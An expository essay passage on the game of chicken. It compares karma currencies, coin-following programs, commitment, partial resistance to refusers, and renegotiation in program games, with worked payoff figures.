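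Under a karma scheme, a player who exaggerates its urgency has to spend karma to do so. The instructions for the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) warned participants that they would run out of karma if they kept bidding high.

In a related test from the 2022 simulations by Elokda and colleagues, most agents were highly urgent 10% of the time, but one in ten was highly urgent more often. The table shows how often these more urgent agents went first.

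| How often they were urgent | With karma | With a controller that sees urgency |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 50% of the time | 43.6% | 68.0% |

These agents really were more urgent, but a controller that relied on their reports would give the same advantage to agents that only pretended to be. Under karma, these agents went first less than half the time. In this version, the karma that winners spent was pooled and shared equally among all agents, so those that spent more per turn had enough for fewer turns.

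This protection against exaggeration also means karma doesn't compensate players with persistently greater needs. Doubling all of a player's payoffs doesn't change its best bid, so player 2 in the doubled game would have no reason to bid differently from player 1. If they bid alike, they would dare equally often and get average payoffs of 4.5 and 9, as with a fair coin. Elokda and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that, under certain conditions, karma maximises the Nash product of long-run gains. It responds to how urgent a turn is compared with the same player's other turns, without comparing urgency between players.

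Food banks in the United States bid for donations with a similar artificial currency. *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) simulated drivers who compete for charging stations. Karma gave them a higher average payoff than serving whoever arrived first or whoever had the earliest deadline. Drivers waited longer on average than under the deadline rule, but the most urgent drivers waited much less.

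In these large populations, no single agent's bids affect the overall distribution of karma, but they would if two programs played only each other. Bids also have to stay secret until both sides have made them. A program that could read its opponent's bid of 4 from memory could bid 5 when its need was urgent and 0 when it wasn't, so it would never bid more than it had to. Censi and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments to keep bids from changing, but, as with Blum's coin toss, these can't hide a bid from an opponent that can read the bidder's memory.

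## When one side refuses to yield

A side that wants more than its share can attack a shared coin in four ways. It can disobey a toss it has lost, but then it crashes and gets 0 instead of 2. It can try to steer the coin, but a hidden random bit from the other side prevents this. It can disguise a disobedient program as an obedient one, but the other program can guard against this by comparing texts or running simulations. Or it can openly submit a program that always dares, and the other side then has to decide how to respond.

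### What refusal earns

Against a coin-following program, an always-dare program gets 7 when it wins the toss and crashes when it loses, so it averages 3.5. Obeying the coin averages 4.5. To see that this holds in general, let h be the payoff of a lone darer, l that of a lone yielder and t the payoff in a crash, and suppose the coin tells a player to dare with probability q. Against a coin-following program, the player averages:

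- Obeying: qh + (1 − q)l
- Always daring: qh + (1 − q)t

Obeying the coin is better than always daring by (1 − q)(l − t). The prize h doesn't affect this difference, because the player collects it on the same tosses either way. In chicken, a crash is worse than yielding alone, so the difference is positive however biased the coin is, as long as the player sometimes loses the toss. For example, a player who wins only 10% of tosses averages 2.5 by obeying and 0.7 by always daring.

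No program does better against a coin-following program than another coin-following program. The opponent's move depends only on the coin, and obeying the coin is the best response to either move. Two coin-following programs are therefore in equilibrium without reading each other.

The table shows what a program earns in Game B, with Game A in brackets where it differs.

| Program | Against coin-following | Against always-dare | Against always-yield |
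|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-following | 4.5 | 1 | 5 (6.5) |
| Always-dare | 3.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Always-yield | 2.5 (4) | 2 | 3 (6) |

Against an always-dare program, following the coin earns 1 and always yielding earns 2. A designer who knows that the other program will always dare therefore does best with one that always yields. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about programs that ignore their input implies that always-dare against always-yield is also an equilibrium.

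Refusing to yield is a gamble that the opponent will give in. Suppose some opponents follow the coin but yield to any program that always dares, while the rest either follow the coin regardless or always dare. Against an opponent that gives in, always daring earns 7 and following the coin earns 4.5, a gain of 2.5. Against either of the others, always daring earns 1 less than following the coin. Always daring therefore earns more on average than following the coin only if more than 2 in 7 opponents would give in.

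### Who commits first

In the textbook version, a driver wins at chicken by removing the steering wheel. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, says such a move works only if the other player can see it and the driver can't undo it. A designer whose program is visible and fixed before the other designer chooses can therefore submit one that always dares and get 7, leaving the other with 2. A program that follows a fair coin would earn the first designer only 4.5.

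The result therefore depends on whether the players commit one after the other or at the same time. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Thomas Schelling with proposing in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat, but adds that he left the order of moves partly unclear. In Nigel Howard's "metagames" of 1971, only one player at a time can respond to the other's move, while the other must play a fixed move, which is an advantage in chicken.

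A reputation can take the place of an irreversible commitment. MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) presents a standard result about a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived opponents. If the long-lived player always makes the move it would like to commit to, which in chicken is Dare, the opponents come to expect that move and respond accordingly. An opponent who plays once has no reason to resist, since it would lose 2 in a crash and any benefit from deterring the long-lived player would go to later opponents.

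Programs that can revise themselves after reading their opponent are in a weak position for the same reason. Suppose a program yields to an always-dare program and follows the coin with every other opponent. It earns 4.5 against a copy of itself, and it earns 2 against an always-dare program, where the plain coin-following program earns 1. But two copies are not in equilibrium, because either designer could switch to an always-dare program and get 7. The plain coin-following program is safer against a designer who knows what it will do, because it follows the coin with every opponent.

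If both sides can revise their programs between rounds, a refusal starts a contest of patience. If one side always dares while the other keeps following the coin, the refuser gets 3.5 per round, 1 less than it would by going back to the coin. Its opponent gets 1 per round, 1 less than it would by giving in. Whichever side outlasts the other gains 2.5 per round from then on, because the refuser gets 7 instead of 4.5 if it wins, and its opponent keeps 4.5 instead of 2 if it wins. The stakes are equal, so the payoffs don't favour the side that wants the fair scheme. With a discount factor of 0.9, the refuser comes out ahead if its opponent gives in after at most 11 rounds.

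This contest would not arise if both sides submitted sealed programs at the same time and could not edit them later. An always-dare program could then gain only if the other side's program, as submitted, yielded to it.

### Yielding just often enough

A program can also yield to an always-dare program with probability x and dare otherwise. The always-dare program then averages 7x and the other averages 2x. Following the coin averages 4.5, so always daring gains nothing over it if x is at most 9/14, or about 64%.

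| Response to an always-dare program | Refuser gets | Resister gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 7 | 2 |
| Yield in 9 rounds out of 14 | 4.5 | 1.29 |
| Follow the coin | 3.5 | 1 |
| Always dare | 0 | 0 |

These figures are the same in Game A and Game B, because the two sides never both yield. If the resister yields exactly 9/14 of the time, the refuser breaks even, so the resister has to yield slightly less often to leave the refuser worse off. At 60%, the refuser gets 4.2 and the resister 1.2. In Game A, programs that would otherwise secure mutual yielding can be more lenient. They only have to keep the refuser from getting more than 6, so the resister can yield 6 times in 7 and average 1.71.

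The idea comes from informal work on bargaining by Yudkowsky (2013), who proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that you accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they never do. Under his rule, you would refuse an opponent who insists on a deal worth 9 to you and 14 to itself, because accepting would reward the demand. You could accept a deal worth 10 to you and 11 to the opponent, because both of you get more than 8 and the opponent still gets less than the 12 it would have had under the fair deal.

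That version needs a suitable intermediate deal. Yudkowsky later made the response random in a work of fiction, which *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) draws on. If someone has $10 to divide and offers you $4, you accept with a probability just under 5/6. The other person keeps $6 if you accept and nothing if you refuse, so on average they earn slightly less than the $5 they would get from an even split.

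Samin applies this to a version of chicken in which a lone darer gets 5, a crash costs each player 100 and a fair coin gives each an average of 2. The resister should yield to a refuser about 97% of the time. The general formula for the highest safe rate is

x = (f − t)/(h − t)

where f is the fair payoff. The worse the crash, the closer x comes to 1, since even a small chance of a terrible crash is enough to deter. In Samin's game, a player who followed the coin against a refuser would lose about 50 per round on average, and one who yields 97% of the time loses about 4. In Games A and B, where a crash is only 2 points worse than yielding, the rule improves on the coin by just 0.29.

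The rate of 9/14 is also safe only against an opponent that always dares. A program that can read the resister's random draw would dare when the draw is Yield and yield when it is Dare. It would average 7 × 9/14 + 2 × 5/14 = 5.21, more than the coin gives it. Against such an opponent, the resister can yield at most half the time.

### Objections to partial resistance

A refuser can exploit the rule if it can try again. A comment on Samin's post describes someone who first offers a 9:1 split, which the rule accepts about half the time, and offers an even split if that fails. This averages 7 out of 10. The same strategy works in chicken if the resister makes one random draw for the whole match and forgives a refuser that backs down. Over ten rounds, the refuser would get 7 every time with probability 9/14, and would otherwise crash once and follow the coin for the other nine rounds. It would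 average 5.95 per round. The resister can prevent this by drawing again in every round, because each new refusal then earns only 4.5 on average.

The rule also takes the fair outcome as given. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and asks the reader to suppose a "magical" definition of fairness. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, another forum discussion, a commenter objects that whoever publishes an acceptance rule first has taken the first mover's position and could use it to demand more. A designer in chicken could insist on a coin that favours its own side 90% of the time, which leaves the other side 2.5, and yield only 36% of the time to anyone who refuses it. This would deter refusal by the same arithmetic as a rule based on a fair coin.

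Another commenter on Samin's post points out that drivers swerve to avoid boulders, so players have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replies that a driver should swerve for a boulder that fell by accident but should resist one that somebody rolled down the hill because drivers swerve for boulders. This distinction is hard to apply even to fully readable programs, because a designer who expects opponents to give in and a designer who never thought about opponents could submit the same one-line program.

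The most serious objection is that the other side may not respond to the rule. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) discusses this problem for future AI systems that bargain with each other. Partial resistance deters a designer who learns about it and then picks the best reply. But the resister chose its own rule before seeing the other program, because waiting would have invited exploitation. The other designer can reason the same way and commit to always daring, in the hope that most opponents will give in. If neither side conditions its choice on the other's, they are playing ordinary chicken with simultaneous moves.

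DiGiovanni claims that nobody can be confident such aggressive commitments will be rare. He doesn't expect them to be the norm, though, because more kinds of opponent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

A lenient resister even lowers the risk of refusing. A refuser loses 1 per round against a program that follows the coin but almost nothing against one that yields just under 9 times in 14, so a few opponents that always give in are then enough to make refusal worthwhile. If 10% of opponents always give in to refusers, the others have to yield about 60% of the time instead of 64% to prevent this. If 2 in 7 always give in, the others can yield only half the time, as they would by following the coin. A comment under Yudkowsky's post argues similarly that the penalty for unfairness has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make exploitation worthwhile.

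### Is the threat to crash credible?

A resister that dares against an always-dare program gets 0, when it would have got 2 by yielding, so its threat to dare is not credible once it has to move. Hubáček and colleagues use a credible punishment against a player who quits a protocol, which is to switch to that player's worst Nash equilibrium. This doesn't help here, because that equilibrium requires the punished player to yield and an always-dare program never will.

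The opposite view is that the designer decides whether to crash when choosing a program. Once the designer has submitted a program that cannot change, nobody makes that decision later. If the other side follows the coin, the instruction to crash against refusers never runs and lowers nobody's payoff. On this view, crashing against a refuser is as much a part of the strategy as yielding after a lost toss.

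The disagreement is partly about whether a designer can override the program after seeing a refusal. If so, the designer can still choose to yield at the moment of the move, and the threat to crash is not credible. If the program is fixed, the threat is credible, but it deters only an opposing designer who knows or guesses the rule beforehand, so a resister whose rule stays secret suffers the crashes without any benefit.

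Even a fixed and visible threat is not always worth making. Compared with always yielding, yielding 9 times in 14 lowers the resister's payoff by 0.71 per round against a designer who refuses regardless. It raises the payoff by 2.5 per round against a designer who would otherwise have refused but follows the coin. Partial resistance is therefore worthwhile if it would deter more than two designers for every seven it would not. The theory of program equilibrium can't determine the actual ratio, because it depends on who the opponents are.

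### Bullies and godfathers in repeated play

In repeated games a player can make the threat through its moves, and the opponent can learn about it from experience. Littman and Stone (2001) tested two such strategies in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. Bully always makes the move that gives it the highest payoff if the opponent adapts, which in chicken is to dare. Godfather aims for an outcome that gives both players more than their security levels. It plays its part in that outcome if the opponent did so in the previous round, and otherwise makes the move that most limits the opponent's payoff. In their version of chicken, Godfather therefore copies the opponent's previous move.

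Each player got 3 if both yielded and 1 if they crashed. A lone darer got 3.5 and a lone yielder 1.5, so this game is closer to Game A than to Game B. The opponents were Q-learners with either no memory or a memory of their own last move. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds of 100 matches. The last two rows of the table follow from the strategies' rules.

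| Opponent | Bully gets | Godfather gets |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without memory | 3.38 | 2.85 |
| Learner that remembers its last move | 3.37 | 2.95 |
| Bully | 1 | 1 |
| Godfather | 1 | 3 |

Bully did best against the learners because they adapted to it. It scored below 3.5 only because they made a random move in 10% of rounds, and half of those moves were Dare. A learner facing Bully would therefore average about 1.48, compared with about 2.95 for the learner with memory against Godfather.

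Godfather can deter only an opponent that can connect its own behaviour with the punishment. The learner without memory could not represent this connection, yet it still yielded most of the time. Littman and Stone's preliminary explanation is that it kept forgetting. The learner would try daring, do well briefly, do badly once Godfather punished it and go back to yielding, in a cycle of a few dozen rounds.

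Littman and Stone note in their slides for AT&T Labs-Research that Bully overpowers the other strategies but, unlike Godfather, loses to itself. This limits how far bullying can spread. Against a mix of Godfathers and learners with memory, Bully earns more than Godfather only when learners make up more than about 82% of the opponents.

Littman and Stone write that chicken creates "an incentive to act stupid", since a player that seems unable to learn will eventually make its opponent back down. Two clever players would each put off learning for as long as possible, which is itself a game of chicken.

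Godfather's rule in chicken is the same as copying the opponent's last move, so the two players dare equally often, give or take one round. Each therefore dares alone equally often too, and their long-run average payoffs are equal whatever the opponent does. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, study a wider class of strategies that let one player fix a relationship between the two payoffs, including equality. The opponent can't get ahead of the copier, so it does best by raising both payoffs, which means alternating in Game B, for 4.5 each, and always yielding in Game A, for 6 each. But the payoffs are also equal if the opponent always dares, because both players then crash in every round after the first.

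Punishing a refuser by copying it therefore loses the punisher a lot if the refuser doesn't learn. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for behaviour that punishes a bully enough while reducing the punisher's own payoff as little as possible. If "enough" means making refusal no better for the bully than the coin, yielding with probability 9/14 achieves this in a single round of chicken against a program that always dares.

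### When both sides refuse

Two always-dare programs crash in every round and get 0 each. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since either designer would do better by yielding, but it can still happen when both designers choose sensibly given their beliefs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example that applies directly to chicken. Each designer expects the other to submit a program that dares unless it reads an always-dare program, in which case it yields. Always daring earns 7 against such a program, so both designers submit always-dare programs, and these crash because both expectations were wrong. Readable code doesn't prevent this, because neither program uses what it reads.

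They propose adding a second stage, in which programs can renegotiate:

1. The program checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both played their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they play the improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults.

In Game B, two programs that always dare by default could agree to replace every crash with mutual yielding, which gives them 3 each, or with a fair coin, which gives them 4.5 each. No pair of programs would then do worse than before, whatever their defaults.

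A designer may still not want a refuser's program to turn a crash into mutual yielding. If it does, an opponent that would have yielded and got 2 can refuse as well and get 3, which leaves the refuser with 3 instead of 7. DiGiovanni raised the same worry in 2023, that a side may opt out of a scheme that prevents conflict if it expects the other side to demand more once conflict is no longer a danger.

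DiGiovanni and colleagues find a level of compromise that avoids this worry. The level is each player's lowest payoff in any outcome that isn't wasteful, which is 2 in both games. If the programs replace a crash with something worth 2 each, such as a fair coin with probability 4/9 and a crash otherwise, an opponent gains no more by refusing than by giving in. They prove that designers always do at least as well, by their own estimates, if they are willing to renegotiate to that level. The proof assumes, among other things, that no designer expects the other program to punish this willingness.

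The guarantee cannot be higher, because there are always beliefs under which the players get no more than this. In chicken, 2 is also the security level, so renegotiation protects two stubborn designers from the worst result of their refusal but does not bring them closer to 4.5.
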